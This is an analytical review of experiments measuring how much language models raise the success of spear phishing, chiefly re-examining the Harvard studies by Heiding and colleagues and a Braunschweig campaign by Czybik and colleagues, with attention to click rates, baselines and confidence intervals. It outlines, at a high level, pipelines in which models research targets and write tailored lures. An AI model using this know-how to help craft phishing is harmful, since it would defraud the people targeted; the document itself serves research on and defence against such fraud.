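# How much language models raise the success of spear phishing and pretexting: the evidence

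## What spear phishing and pretexting are, and how their success is measured

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy person or organisation, usually by email, to get someone to do something harmful, such as give up a password, open an infected file or pay a false invoice. In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same message to many people and needs only a few to respond. In spear phishing, the attacker uses facts about one person to tailor the message to them. Language models, the AI systems that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write tailored messages in seconds, and researchers have been studying whether this makes the fraud succeed more often.

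Suppose a criminal wants money from a school. In generic phishing, the criminal might tell fifty thousand strangers that a parcel is waiting for them. In spear phishing, the criminal writes to the school's bursar by name, mentions the gym's new roof, and poses as someone in the roofing firm's accounts office to say that the firm has changed its bank account. The false identity and the cover story together form the pretext. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, define a pretext as "the story behind the message" and point out that personal details can also make it fail. If the gym has no new roof, mentioning one gives the bursar a reason for suspicion that the parcel message would not.

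Crime statistics use "pretexting" more narrowly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly analysis of security incidents, reserves the word for attacks that build a trusted relationship through made-up scenarios, often by voice. It counts phishing in 16 per cent of breaches and pretexting in 6 per cent. The two categories overlap, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which publishes mappings between systems for recording attacks, notes that phishing usually involves some pretexting but often stops short of an invented scenario. One email about the roof would probably count as phishing, and a week of friendly correspondence with the "accounts office" as pretexting.

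Personalisation is also a matter of degree, so two studies of "personalised phishing" may have tested messages with quite different amounts of tailoring. Francia and colleagues use four levels, from the name of the workplace to a named coworker and a shared project. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) uses three: little or no tailoring, knowledge of where someone works or studies, and knowledge of their current projects, interests and acquaintances.

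### The steps of an attack

An attack on the bursar runs through seven steps, and a language model is more useful at some of them than at others.

1. Choosing a target. Bursars pay invoices, so the criminal picks the bursar. Software can sort public profiles for likely or valuable victims, and it could do so before modern language models existed.
2. Finding facts. Somebody has to learn about the roof. MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, records that the hacking group Star Blizzard researched its victims' interests and their social and professional contacts. A language model with access to web search can do much of this reading. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that did it, typically stopping after two to five sources per person.
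3. Inventing the sender and the story. This is where a language model has most to offer, since the work consists of turning facts into plausible prose. Spear phishing used to be the rarer kind because research and writing took so much time, as Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, observe.
4. Delivery. The message has to get past the filters, and good prose is only part of that. When Heiding and colleagues tried out ordinary spam for their control group, many email programs blocked it, often because other people had already reported the same text or links.
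5. The click. The bursar opens the link, or replies.
6. Compromise, meaning a harmful result beyond the click. The bursar enters a password or sends the payment. If the bursar first writes back with questions, a language model can answer them.
7. Loss. The money is gone, unless the bank stops the transfer. A model's text has little influence by this stage.

Criminals use AI at several of these points, including targeting and gaining first access, according to Verizon. It reports that the median attacker in its data researched or used AI help for 15 different documented techniques. This is evidence that attackers have adopted AI, but it doesn't establish whether their attacks worked any better.

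### What a success rate counts

Most experiments track targets only as far as the click. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), written for the US standards institute, defines the click rate as the number of people who clicked divided by the number to whom the organisation sent the message. Some researchers divide by the number delivered instead, which can change the result considerably. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails, filters stop 400 and 60 people click, the click rate is 6 per cent of messages sent and 10 per cent of messages delivered. A better-written email might raise the rate among delivered messages even if a good filter keeps the rate among sent messages low.

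Dawkins and Jacobs also warn against reading a click rate alone, because some messages are much harder to recognise as phishing than others. Their scale rates an email's difficulty by its visible warning signs and by how well its premise fits the recipient's work. An email about an unpaid invoice, for example, fits a bursar's work better than a biology teacher's. So a 30 per cent click rate for AI-written emails is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the click rate for human-written emails sent to similar people under the same conditions.

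Other studies ask people how they would respond to a message instead of sending it to them. Francia and colleagues measured this "click intention" in *Engineered Persuasion*, in a survey that told participants beforehand that the messages were simulated. Such answers can help rank messages against each other, but they can't show how a busy person would behave without warning. Real clicks do record behaviour, but they are a poor guide to whether an attack leads to compromise.

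### Three comparisons that need different evidence

The claim that "AI makes phishing more effective" can mean at least three things.

The claim that language models raise the success of spear phishing can mean that AI-written spear phishing succeeds more often than generic phishing. This is an easy standard to meet. The comparison changes both the author and the amount of tailoring, and tailoring alone may explain the difference.

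The claim that language models raise success can mean that AI beats a skilled human author. Testing this requires people who are good at deception to write for the same kind of recipient as the AI, ideally using the same facts. The result can differ sharply depending on the comparison. Heiding and colleagues recorded a click rate of 54 per cent for AI messages, the same as for messages by human experts but far above the 12 per cent for generic phishing. AI with human help reached 56 per cent.

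Raising success can also mean that an attacker achieves more with AI than the same attacker would without it. This is called uplift, and it is the relevant comparison for anyone worried about crime. AI that only matches human experts could provide almost any amount of uplift, depending on who uses it. A gang that already employs a fluent writer gains little per message from such a tool, while a thief who can barely write the victim's language may gain a great deal. Uplift can also come entirely from sending more messages, even if each one is no better than before.

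In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that studies of AI models anyone can download should assess marginal risk, meaning how much misuse these models add beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. To do this, a study must first describe the existing threat and the existing defences, such as email filters, which work against spear phishing whether a human or a machine wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They found no evidence of marginal risk in one of the seven, a 2023 paper on spear phishing by Julian Hazell. They add that this does not make such studies flawed. A study can show that a model writes convincing lures without showing that this ability increases the overall danger.

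### Percentage points, ratios and confidence intervals

The same result can sound large or small depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people click on a human-written email, and 30 of another 1,000 click on an AI-written one. The click rates are 2 and 3 per cent. The difference is one percentage point, but the ratio is 1.5, which can accurately be reported as a 50 per cent increase. If the rates were 40 and 60 per cent, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference would be 20 percentage points, and 200 more people would click on the AI-written email instead of 10 more.

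According to the summary of Verizon's report, the median click rate in simulated campaigns, the harmless phishing tests that organisations run on their own staff, was 40 per cent higher for phone-based messages than for email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a company announcement, gives the underlying rates as 2 per cent for phone-based messages and 1.4 per cent for email, a difference of 0.6 percentage points, or six more people in every thousand. Both the ratio and the difference are legitimate measures. The ratio matters to an attacker who wants more victims from the same number of messages, while a defender can use the difference to work out how many more staff will be caught.

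Chance also affects these figures, especially in small experiments, and a 95 per cent confidence interval indicates by how much. For a click rate p among n people, the interval is approximately p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 20 of 100 people click, the interval runs from about 12 to 28 per cent. If 2,000 of 10,000 click, it runs from about 19 to 21 per cent. The "95 per cent" means that if researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

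A comparison of two kinds of email should use the confidence interval around the difference in their click rates. Suppose 20 of 100 people click on the human-written email and 30 of 100 click on the AI-written one. The difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 22. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment can't rule out that the two emails are equally effective, but it doesn't show that they are. With 150 people in each group and the same click rates, the interval runs from just above 0 to about 20, so it excludes zero.

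Verizon uses a simpler rule for its charts, which is not to call one bar bigger than another if their intervals overlap. The rule is safe but a little too strict. In the example with 150 people per group, the intervals of 14 to 26 per cent and 23 to 37 per cent overlap, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. All these calculations account only for chance, not for a carelessly written human baseline or a count that includes clicks made by machines.

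### Personalisation before language models

In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues tested a phishing attack on students at their own university, Indiana (*Social Phishing*, 2005). They collected friendships from public social network pages and sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a site that plainly did not belong to the university but asked for the student's university password. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The university's login service checked each password, so the researchers could tell real ones from false ones without storing any.

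Of the 487 students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 gave a valid password (72 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 68 to 76). Of the 94 who received one from the stranger, 15 did (16 per cent, with an interval of 9 to 23). The difference is 56 percentage points, and the ratio is 4.5. Success here meant compromise, measured by whether the student gave a valid password, which is a stricter test than the clicks most later studies rely on.

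Both groups received the same wording under different sender names, and a simple program had taken the familiar names from public pages, so writing skill can't explain the gap. A familiar name worked even in some very odd messages. In a further part of the experiment, a coding error sent people an email that was addressed to somebody else and named the recipient as its original author. It still succeeded with 139 of 260 recipients (53 per cent).

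The 72 per cent rate is not one to expect elsewhere, because Jagatic and colleagues picked students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online. They wanted typical phishing victims, not typical students. The control rate may be high as well. The 2007 journal version of *Social Phishing* suggests that the stranger's university address lent some credibility, and cites a survey in which only 3 per cent of people admitted giving information to phishers. It also cites a test at the West Point military academy that used a pretext suited to its audience but did not exploit friendship. In that test, 80 per cent of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel.

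Eleven years after Jagatic and colleagues automated the search for facts, John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security firm ZeroFOX automated the writing as well. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* describes their program, which picked out promising Twitter users and wrote each a short post on a subject the user often mentioned, with a harmless tracked link. It ran on a small neural network, only distantly related to today's language models and much weaker. Its English was poor, but that hardly mattered on Twitter. The program sent 90 posts, and two days later Seymour and Tully reported a success rate of 30 to 66 per cent.

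That range reflects uncertainty about who clicked and is not a confidence interval. All 90 links received visits, because social networks and other services use automatic programs to check links for danger. In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) report that 30 per cent of the clicks came through Twitter's own link service, and they took these to be human. Another 36 per cent came from countries where automatic visits seemed unlikely. The lower figure is safer, but with 27 clicks from 90 posts, chance alone gives it an interval of roughly 20 to 40 per cent.

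Seymour and Tully compared their result with rates of 5 to 14 per cent for bulk phishing and 45 per cent for manual spear phishing. Both figures come from other people's studies, which involved different victims and channels. One source in the 2018 paper measures compromise rather than clicks, since it counts people who entered their credentials on a phishing site. The comparison shows only that their program plausibly beat bulk phishing.

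They also had the program and a human compete for two hours to get clicks on Twitter. The program reached 819 people and drew at most 275 clicks, while the human drew 49. In the 2018 paper the human reached 129 people, which gives a rate of 38 per cent per message against the program's 34. Seymour and Tully's conference slides give the human about 200 targets, which lowers the human's rate to roughly 25 per cent, below the program's. The published record therefore does not settle which of them wrote the better lure. The human was also pasting ready-made messages, so the result does not show how well a skilled deceiver could do. The program had a much clearer lead in total clicks, with more than five times as many in the same two hours, nearly all because it posted so much faster.

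## The Harvard experiments: from behind human experts to level with them

Heiding and colleagues, a team based mainly at Harvard, compared language models with human experts in deception, who were stronger opponents than the person who had raced Seymour and Tully's program. They ran the experiment in 2023 and again in 2024, sending real emails to recipients who did not know the study was about phishing. The experts got far more clicks in 2023, but the click rates were level in 2024, and the team concluded that AI had caught up with human experts and would soon overtake them.

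### The V-Triad and the 2023 experiment

The human-written emails followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for writing deceptive emails from a 2022 book by Arun Vishwanath, a member of the research team. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts. An email has credibility if it looks legitimate. It has compatibility if it makes sense for this person to receive it. For example, a link to next term's timetable suits a student who is expecting one, but not a student at another university, however genuine the email looks. An email has customizability if it behaves as the recipient expects, for example when they follow a link or change a setting. The theory behind the rules is that people rarely examine an email closely and instead rely on habit and a few familiar cues, so an email that fits both arouses little suspicion.

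The team recruited 112 people through flyers and email lists around the university, offering each a $5 gift card. At sign-up, recruits listed their hobbies, the brands they had recently bought and the newsletters they read. The team told them it would use the answers to send targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that it would record clicks.

It then split the recruits at random into four groups of about 28 and sent each group a different email about the coffee chain Starbucks. The control group got an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers. The second group got an offer written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and the third got an offer people wrote using the V-Triad's rules. The fourth got an email written by GPT-4 with people using the V-Triad to guide it. They kept asking for drafts until one read well and mentioned the recipient's university, and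 they added a logo.

The click rate among all recruits was 19 per cent for the control email, 30 for GPT-4's, 43 for the combination and 69 for those people wrote using the V-Triad. The lead of the skilfully written human emails over GPT-4's is too large to put down to chance. With 28 people per group, the difference of 39 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 63. GPT-4's 11-point lead over the control email, an off-the-shelf scam, is much less certain. Its interval is about −11 to 33, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 improved on the scam.

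Each of these rates comes from a single email, so small details can affect them. For instance, GPT-4's email left out the name of the recipients' university, which the human-written email included, and this may explain some of GPT-4's lower rate. A minor change to the prompt fixed the omission in the combined version.

The emails were also barely personalised. Amazon was the only strong common theme in the recruits' answers, and more than 60 per cent named it. The team wanted one topic for everybody and chose Starbucks, which had just opened a café near the campus and which more than 5 per cent had named. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, class the experiment as a study of generic phishing with no human spear phishing to compare against. That seems right, because an email that greets a student by name and mentions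 their university is only slightly more personalised than a bulk message.

### Why the 2023 rates are ranges

The published click rates are 19 to 28 per cent for the control email, 30 to 44 for GPT-4, 43 to 81 for the combination and 69 to 79 for the V-Triad. The ranges come from two ways of counting the same clicks and are not confidence intervals.

Only 77 of the 112 recruits answered the follow-up email and claimed their gift card, although all had said they wanted it. Heiding and colleagues suspected that the others rarely checked their email. The lower figure in each range counts every recruit, while the upper figure leaves out those who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up.

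Leaving out the silent recruits can only raise a click rate, because none of them clicked. The combination shows how large the effect can be. If its group had 28 members, the two percentages imply that about 12 people clicked, about 3 did not click but answered the follow-up, and about 13 did neither. If none of those 13 saw the email, 12 of the 15 people who did see it clicked, or about 80 per cent. If all 13 saw it and ignored it, the rate was 12 of 28, or 43 per cent. The true rate is probably between the two.

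It also pushes some rates up more than others. Dividing the lower figure by the upper one gives the share of each group that counted as active. This was about two thirds for the control and GPT-4 groups, 87 per cent for the V-Triad group and 53 per cent for the combination. Adding GPT-4 therefore lowered the human writers' rate by 26 percentage points on the lower figures but raised it by 2 on the upper ones. This comparison is the closest either experiment comes to measuring uplift for a skilled attacker, and it doesn't show whether the uplift was positive.

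The team's own summaries were more confident. In the journal version, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues concluded that the combination did almost as well as the V-Triad alone, or better. "Almost as well" is generous, since the low ends of the ranges were 43 per cent for the combination and 69 for the V-Triad. In an article for business readers, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath replaced the ranges with single figures of 37 per cent for GPT-4, 62 for the combination and 74 for the V-Triad. These are the midpoints of the ranges, and there is no particular reason to think the true rates lie there.

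The same article opens by stating that 60 per cent of participants fell for "AI-automated" phishing, a rate it calls comparable to that of human experts. But by the article's own labels, the automated emails were the ones GPT-4 wrote alone, and these had a rate of 37 per cent. The emails with a rate close to 60 per cent were ones that experts had helped to produce. Readers of the summary would have thought that automated phishing already matched human experts, though the team had not yet published an experiment in which it did.

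### The 2024 experiment

For the 2024 experiment, the team automated the research as well as the writing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe the tool they used in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and later in a journal. The tool starts from a list of people. A program built on GPT-4o searches the web for each person and writes a profile covering their interests, work and the people they work with. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the profile into an email. The tool sends the email and records whether the recipient opens the link.

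The process was fully automatic in the sense that no person had to work on individual emails. But the model followed a long set of instructions that the team had written and refined through testing, using the V-Triad and other established principles of persuasion. The automated emails therefore depended partly on the same human expertise they were being compared with.

*Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a summary the team posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that a manual check of 51 profiles found 88 per cent (about 45) accurate and useful, 8 per cent (about 4) accurate but not useful, and 4 per cent (about 2) inaccurate. Recruits had stated their university and field when they signed up, and the tool used both to find the right person, even when the name was common. A criminal who starts with only a list of names might do worse, though someone working through a university's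 staff pages would have much the same information.

The team recruited 101 people in the same way as before and randomised them to four groups. The percentages imply these counts:

- Control email, adapted from real spam: 3 of 26 clicked (12 per cent).
- Email by human experts: 13 of 24 (54 per cent).
- Fully automated emails: 14 of 26 (54 per cent).
- Automated emails that people could correct before sending: 14 of 25 (56 per cent).

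The last two groups produced the same number of clicks. The click rate was 2 percentage points higher with human corrections only because that group had one fewer person. The team changed the text of 48 per cent of the emails in that group, usually by only a word or a few words, and improved the underlying research for 8 per cent.

These rates count everyone in the group, like the lower figures from 2023. Heiding and colleagues report in the preprint that only 60 of the 101 recruits were active, meaning that they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Since 44 clicked, only 16 of the 57 who did not click gave any sign of having read their email. Some of the other 41 may have seen the message and ignored it, while others may never have opened it. Counting only active recruits would raise the overall click rate from 44 to 73 per cent.

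### The reasons recruits gave

Recruits who clicked were taken to a survey about why they had clicked and whether anything had seemed suspicious. Those who did not click got similar questions about a week later. In both groups that received AI-written emails, about 40 per cent of the answers mentioned personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20 per cent for the expert email and none for the control. One recruit wrote that the email contained relevant information about their research, "which made me trust it". Recruits rated the presentation of the AI and expert emails about equally. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address, which used a domain the team had bought for the experiment.

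Recruits noticed the AI's tailoring about twice as often as the experts', but they clicked on the AI's emails no more often. Perhaps an appealing offer can substitute for personal detail. Several recruits said they clicked because they were looking for a job or applying for similar research programmes, and a well-aimed general invitation would attract them too.

The 2023 answers suggest the same thing. The free gift card attracted some recruits but made others suspicious, one of whom reasoned that companies don't give things away. Heiding and colleagues took this as evidence that phishing works better when the attacker adapts it to the person, but neither experiment tested the idea by varying only the amount of personal detail.

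The answers are also weak evidence about causes. People were explaining a decision after the fact, some a week later, in response to a question about suspicion. In 2023, eight recruits mentioned the sender's odd address, but the team acknowledges that these recruits may have looked at it only after the survey prompted them. For the 2024 answers, the researchers agreed on the categories through discussion. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not have several people sort the answers independently and compare the results.

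### Does 54 against 54 mean parity?

Two equal percentages from small groups are compatible with a large difference in the wider population. The standard error of a difference between two click rates is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). For 14 of 26 against 13 of 24, this gives

√(0.538 × 0.462/26 + 0.542 × 0.458/24) ≈ 0.141.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 27.7 percentage points. The observed difference is a third of a point in the experts' favour, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 28 points worse for the AI to 27 points better. True rates of 42 per cent for the AI and 66 per cent for the experts would fit the data, as would the reverse. Pooling the two groups that received AI-written emails narrows the interval only slightly, to about 24 points either way, because the expert group still has only 24 people.

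The experiment was not designed to measure the gap between AI and human experts. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size assuming a large effect, which was reasonable for comparing AI with ordinary spam. With 25 people per group and rates near 54 per cent, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between AI and experts only if the true gap was around 35 percentage points or more. The team would have needed about 760 people in each group to narrow the confidence interval to 5 points either way.

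The human baseline rests on a single email, a weakness that a larger sample would not have fixed. The "human experts" were the authors themselves, and they wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join research projects open to people from any discipline. The AI wrote a separate email for each recipient. Both rates were 54 per cent, but the AI's is an average over 26 emails, while the experts' comes from one. A different idea for that email might have produced a rate of 35 or 75 per cent, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that.

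The expert and automated emails also drew on different information. The expert email, which the team called semi-personalised, used only the recruits' connection with a university, while the automated emails could refer to a person's own projects and colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the AI would match the same experts if they had the same profiles. The team did research and write emails by hand for four people to time the work, which took about 34 minutes per person. At that pace, writing to everyone in the expert-email group would have taken less than 14 hours, so a stronger human baseline was feasible.

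The design also favoured the human experts in one way. Their recipients were all people at universities, an unusually uniform audience, so one research invitation could appeal to most of them. Heiding and colleagues say the same email would probably fail in a company or with a more mixed group. The AI's method doesn't depend on recipients having so much in common, so it might have outperformed the experts with a mixed audience.

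A formatting error further complicates the result for the human experts. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended beyond the intended words to the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73 per cent). The team compares this with 54 per cent for the whole expert group, but that group includes the 11. Of the 13 recipients whose emails were formatted correctly, 5 clicked (38 per cent).

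The difference between 8 of 11 and 5 of 13 could easily be chance, since its interval runs from about −3 to 72 points. If it is real, the huge block of link text may have drawn more clicks because it was hard to miss or easy to tap by accident. The team also suggests that the clumsy mistake may have made the email seem more human. Only one recipient mentioned the error. The expert email drew 5 clicks from 13 people when it was sent as intended. The automated emails' click rate was 15 points higher, with an interval of about −17 to 48. The error could therefore be hiding an AI advantage, but these data aren't enough to establish one.

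Another problem is that the recruits had volunteered for a study, supplied their university and field, and agreed to receive targeted emails, so a message about their work was roughly what they expected. This probably raised click rates in every group, so 54 per cent is a poor guide to how often such emails would succeed with people who had not agreed to receive them. It may also have raised rates more in some groups than in others, because an email about a recruit's own research looks more like the promised targeted message than ordinary spam does.

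The evidence for the AI's lead over the control email is much stronger. The automated emails got 14 clicks from one group of 26 people, and the control email got 3 from another group of 26. The difference is 42 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 20 to 65. The simple formula behind that interval is rough with so few clicks, but a method better suited to small counts gives a similar interval of 17 to 61. The ratio of the two click rates is less stable. It is 4.7, but one more click on the control email would have lowered it to 3.5.

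However, that lead was measured against a single, weak control email, which advertised a $320 workshop starting on 1 February 2024. The expert email gave a deadline in November 2024, so if the two went out together, the control advertised an event that had finished months earlier. The team had also toned down the wording of the original spam until email programs accepted it. The 42-point lead therefore reflects the offer, its price and its date as well as the writing and tailoring. The experts achieved an equally large lead over the control with one email written without AI.

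The 2024 experiment shows that an automated system could research strangers, write to them individually and get far more clicks than a poor piece of spam. It does not show whether the system was as good as human experts. It also measured only clicks, since the link led to a survey and nobody had the chance to give away a password or money.

### Can two experiments show a trend?

The figures below put the two experiments side by side. The fair comparison is between the columns that count all recruits.

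| Email | 2023, all recruits | 2023, active recruits only | 2024, all recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30% | 44% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43% | 81% | 56% |
| Human experts | 69% | 79% | 54% |

AI alone trailed the experts by 39 points in 2023 and by almost nothing in 2024. If each 2023 group had 28 members, the interval for this change runs from about 2 to 75 points. It just excludes zero, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole change. The AI's click rate rose by 24 points. The other 15 points came from a fall in the experts' click rate, and it is unlikely that human experts got worse at deception in a year.

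Too much else changed between the two experiments to attribute the AI's improvement to better models. The 2023 emails offered a coffee voucher, while the 2024 emails mostly concerned research. In 2023, recruits who did not click got the same email again three days later, but the team describes no repeat in 2024. GPT-4 wrote one email for its whole group from a short request in 2023, whereas Claude wrote a separate email for each person in 2024, using that person's profile and long instructions that incorporated the V-Triad.

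Given those instructions, the automated emails of 2024 are probably better compared with the 2023 combination, in which people also used the V-Triad to guide a model. The click rate rose from 43 to 54 per cent between the two, a gain of 11 points with an interval of about −16 to 37. Much of the apparent progress may have come from writing the experts' rules into the instructions once, so that nobody had to apply them to each email. That would still matter to an attacker, because it makes expertise reusable, but it is different from a model becoming more persuasive.

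Heiding and colleagues also measured progress by how much they would have wanted to change in the AI's emails. By their own scoring, 71 per cent needed no changes in 2024, against 25 per cent in 2023. The 2023 scores are all multiples of 25 per cent, so they may rest on only four emails, the number the team made with GPT-4 alone that year. The scoring also seems to have depended on when it was done. The team edited 12 of the 25 emails it could correct before sending, but its overall figures imply that, looking back, it would have edited only about 3 of the 26 fully automated ones, although the same tool wrote both sets. The journal version's discussion puts the 25 per cent beside the 88 per cent of accurate profiles as if the two measured the same thing, but the 25 per cent is a score for writing emails, while the 88 per cent is for research on people, which the 2023 experiment had not automated.

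In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues drew a straight line through the 2023 and 2024 results and projected that AI would soon outperform human experts. A straight line fits any two points, so the fit doesn't support the forecast. The forecast may still have come true, since models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the 2026 journal version contains no click rates for newer models. To separate the effect of better models from that of better instructions, the team would have had to test GPT-4 again in 2024, with the same profiles and instructions as Claude and with recruits from the same pool.

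## The Braunschweig experiment: personalised emails to thousands of university staff

The Harvard experiments tested groups of about 25 volunteers. Czybik and colleagues, a team mainly from Berlin and Bochum, tested AI-written spear phishing on the staff of a whole university, TU Braunschweig in Germany. They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's compulsory phishing training.

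Czybik and colleagues presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. About 10 per cent of recipients clicked on AI-written spear phishing, compared with 4 per cent for generic phishing and 24 per cent for spear phishing by a human expert. The team concluded that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate. But most of the people who got generic emails differed from those who got personalised ones. Among similar people, the click rate for AI-personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high as for generic ones.

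### Who got which email

The team started from email addresses and searched the web for each one, as an attacker would. It found public information linked to 4,010 employees (52 per cent), so only they could receive spear phishing. The other 3,731 all got generic phishing, and the team split them at random between a human-written email and an AI-written one.

The team picked 100 of the 4,010 people at random to receive spear phishing by a human. It sorted the other 3,910 into three groups of similar size by the length of their AI-compiled profiles. In each group, 200 people chosen at random got generic phishing, half of it human-written and half AI-written. The remaining 3,310 got AI-written spear phishing. The 600 make a fair comparison possible because they are the only people with public information who got generic phishing.

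The four kinds of email were as follows:

- **AI spear phishing.** Small language models running on the team's own hardware read up to five web pages per person, wrote a profile, chose one of 12 invented senders and composed an email. Most of the emails were about university matters, such as conferences, seminars and possible collaborations.
- **Human spear phishing.** A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing to them, using the same invented senders.
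- **AI generic phishing.** GPT-4o drafted three emails and the team chose one, an invitation to a staff survey about internal communications.
- **Human generic phishing.** The team adapted a template from the university's earlier training, which asked staff to change a password.

Clicking the link led to a page explaining that the email was part of the training. Like the Harvard experiment, this one therefore measured how many people clicked, not how many would have been compromised.

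| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate (delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI generic phishing | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human generic phishing | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first click rate as 10.0 per cent, but that is clicks divided by emails sent. They meant to divide by emails delivered, as they did for the other three rates. The error slightly understates how well the AI did.

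The generic phishing emails written by a human and by an AI showed no clear difference in click rate. The AI email's rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Each rate comes from a single email, so this is weak evidence about AI and human authors in general. It does suggest that any advantage the AI spear phishing had came from the tailoring or the topics, rather than from AI authorship alone.

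### How much personalisation added

The paper's exact figure for "almost triples" is 2.74, the ratio of the click rate for all spear phishing (354 of 3,276) to the rate for all generic phishing (144 of 3,653). The 354 clicks include 24 on emails written by the human expert. Without those emails, the ratio is 2.6.

*AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives the increase as "three times" at the top but as a factor of 2.4 further down. The lower figure matches the AI's 10.0 per cent divided by the 4.1 per cent for the generic email written by humans.

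All of these ratios compare dissimilar groups. Everyone who received AI spear phishing had public information online, while 85 per cent of those who received generic phishing had none. Among people who got the same generic emails, 32 of the 547 with public information clicked (5.9 per cent), compared with 112 of the 3,106 without it (3.6 per cent). The difference is 2.2 points, with an interval of about 0.2 to 4.3. One possible reason is that more of the people without a web presence seldom opened their mailboxes.

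The fair comparison leaves out the people without public information:

| Comparison | Spear phishing | Generic phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 354 of 3,276 (10.8%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.7 |
| AI-written spear phishing only | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.6 |
| AI-written spear phishing, only people with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

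The last ratio has an interval of about 1.2 to 2.5, so a near-tripling looks unlikely. The difference in click rates is 4.5 percentage points, with an interval of 2.3 to 6.8. Of the 3,177 people who got AI spear phishing, 330 clicked. If all 3,177 had received the generic emails instead, about 186 would probably have clicked.

The correction matters because Czybik and colleagues apply the 2.74 to "users with public information", and the figure for that group in their data is 1.8. They also describe the effect as consistent whether a human or an AI wrote the generic email. But in that group, the click rate for AI spear phishing was 2.1 times that of the human-written generic email (14 clicks from 283 people) and only 1.5 times that of the AI-written one (18 from 264). The 1.5-fold advantage is small enough that chance could explain it.

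The 1.8 is still good evidence that the AI's spear phishing beat these two generic emails, because the team randomly assigned the emails among people with public information. It is less clear that the personal details caused the difference, because the emails also differed in other ways.

The most important of these is the topic. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report on ten simulated phishing emails sent to nearly 20,000 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. The average click rate ranged from 1.8 per cent for an email about a password to 30.8 per cent for one about holiday policy. The choice of topic can therefore change the click rate 17-fold without any tailoring to the individual. The two emails about accounts and passwords had the lowest rates, which suggests that Braunschweig's password email was a weak baseline.

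The comparison email was also familiar, because the team modelled it closely on two password-themed campaigns the university had run in 2024. Those had click rates of 5.3 per cent among academic staff and 7.0 per cent among other staff, while the team's email had a rate of 4.1 per cent. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may have become better at spotting such messages, though they also mention holidays and inactive accounts as possible reasons. If staff had learned to recognise this kind of email, part of the AI's advantage came from sending something they hadn't seen before.

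An email sent to 2,000 colleagues is also easier to expose, because one person who spots it can warn the whole office. A warning about a personalised email helps other people less. This is a real advantage of spear phishing, but it is separate from how persuasive each email is. At a Dutch ministry, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, assigned whole work units to the same treatment so that colleagues in different groups would be less likely to influence each other, whereas the Braunschweig team assigned individuals.

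Delivery rates also differed, for reasons that remain unclear. Among people without public information, 88 per cent of those assigned the human-written email received it, against 79 per cent of those assigned the AI-written one. The team had split these people at random, so dead addresses can't explain the gap. The cause was probably something about the messages or how they were sent. Among people with public information, 91 per cent of the generic emails and 96 per cent of the AI spear phishing emails arrived. This difference hardly affects the main result, since calculating the ratio from emails sent rather than delivered only raises it from 1.8 to 1.9.

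The team could have isolated the effect of personal details by sending untailored invitations to some of the people who had public information available about them. If these invitations had come from the same senders and been for the same conferences and seminars, tailoring would have been the main difference between them and the AI's emails.

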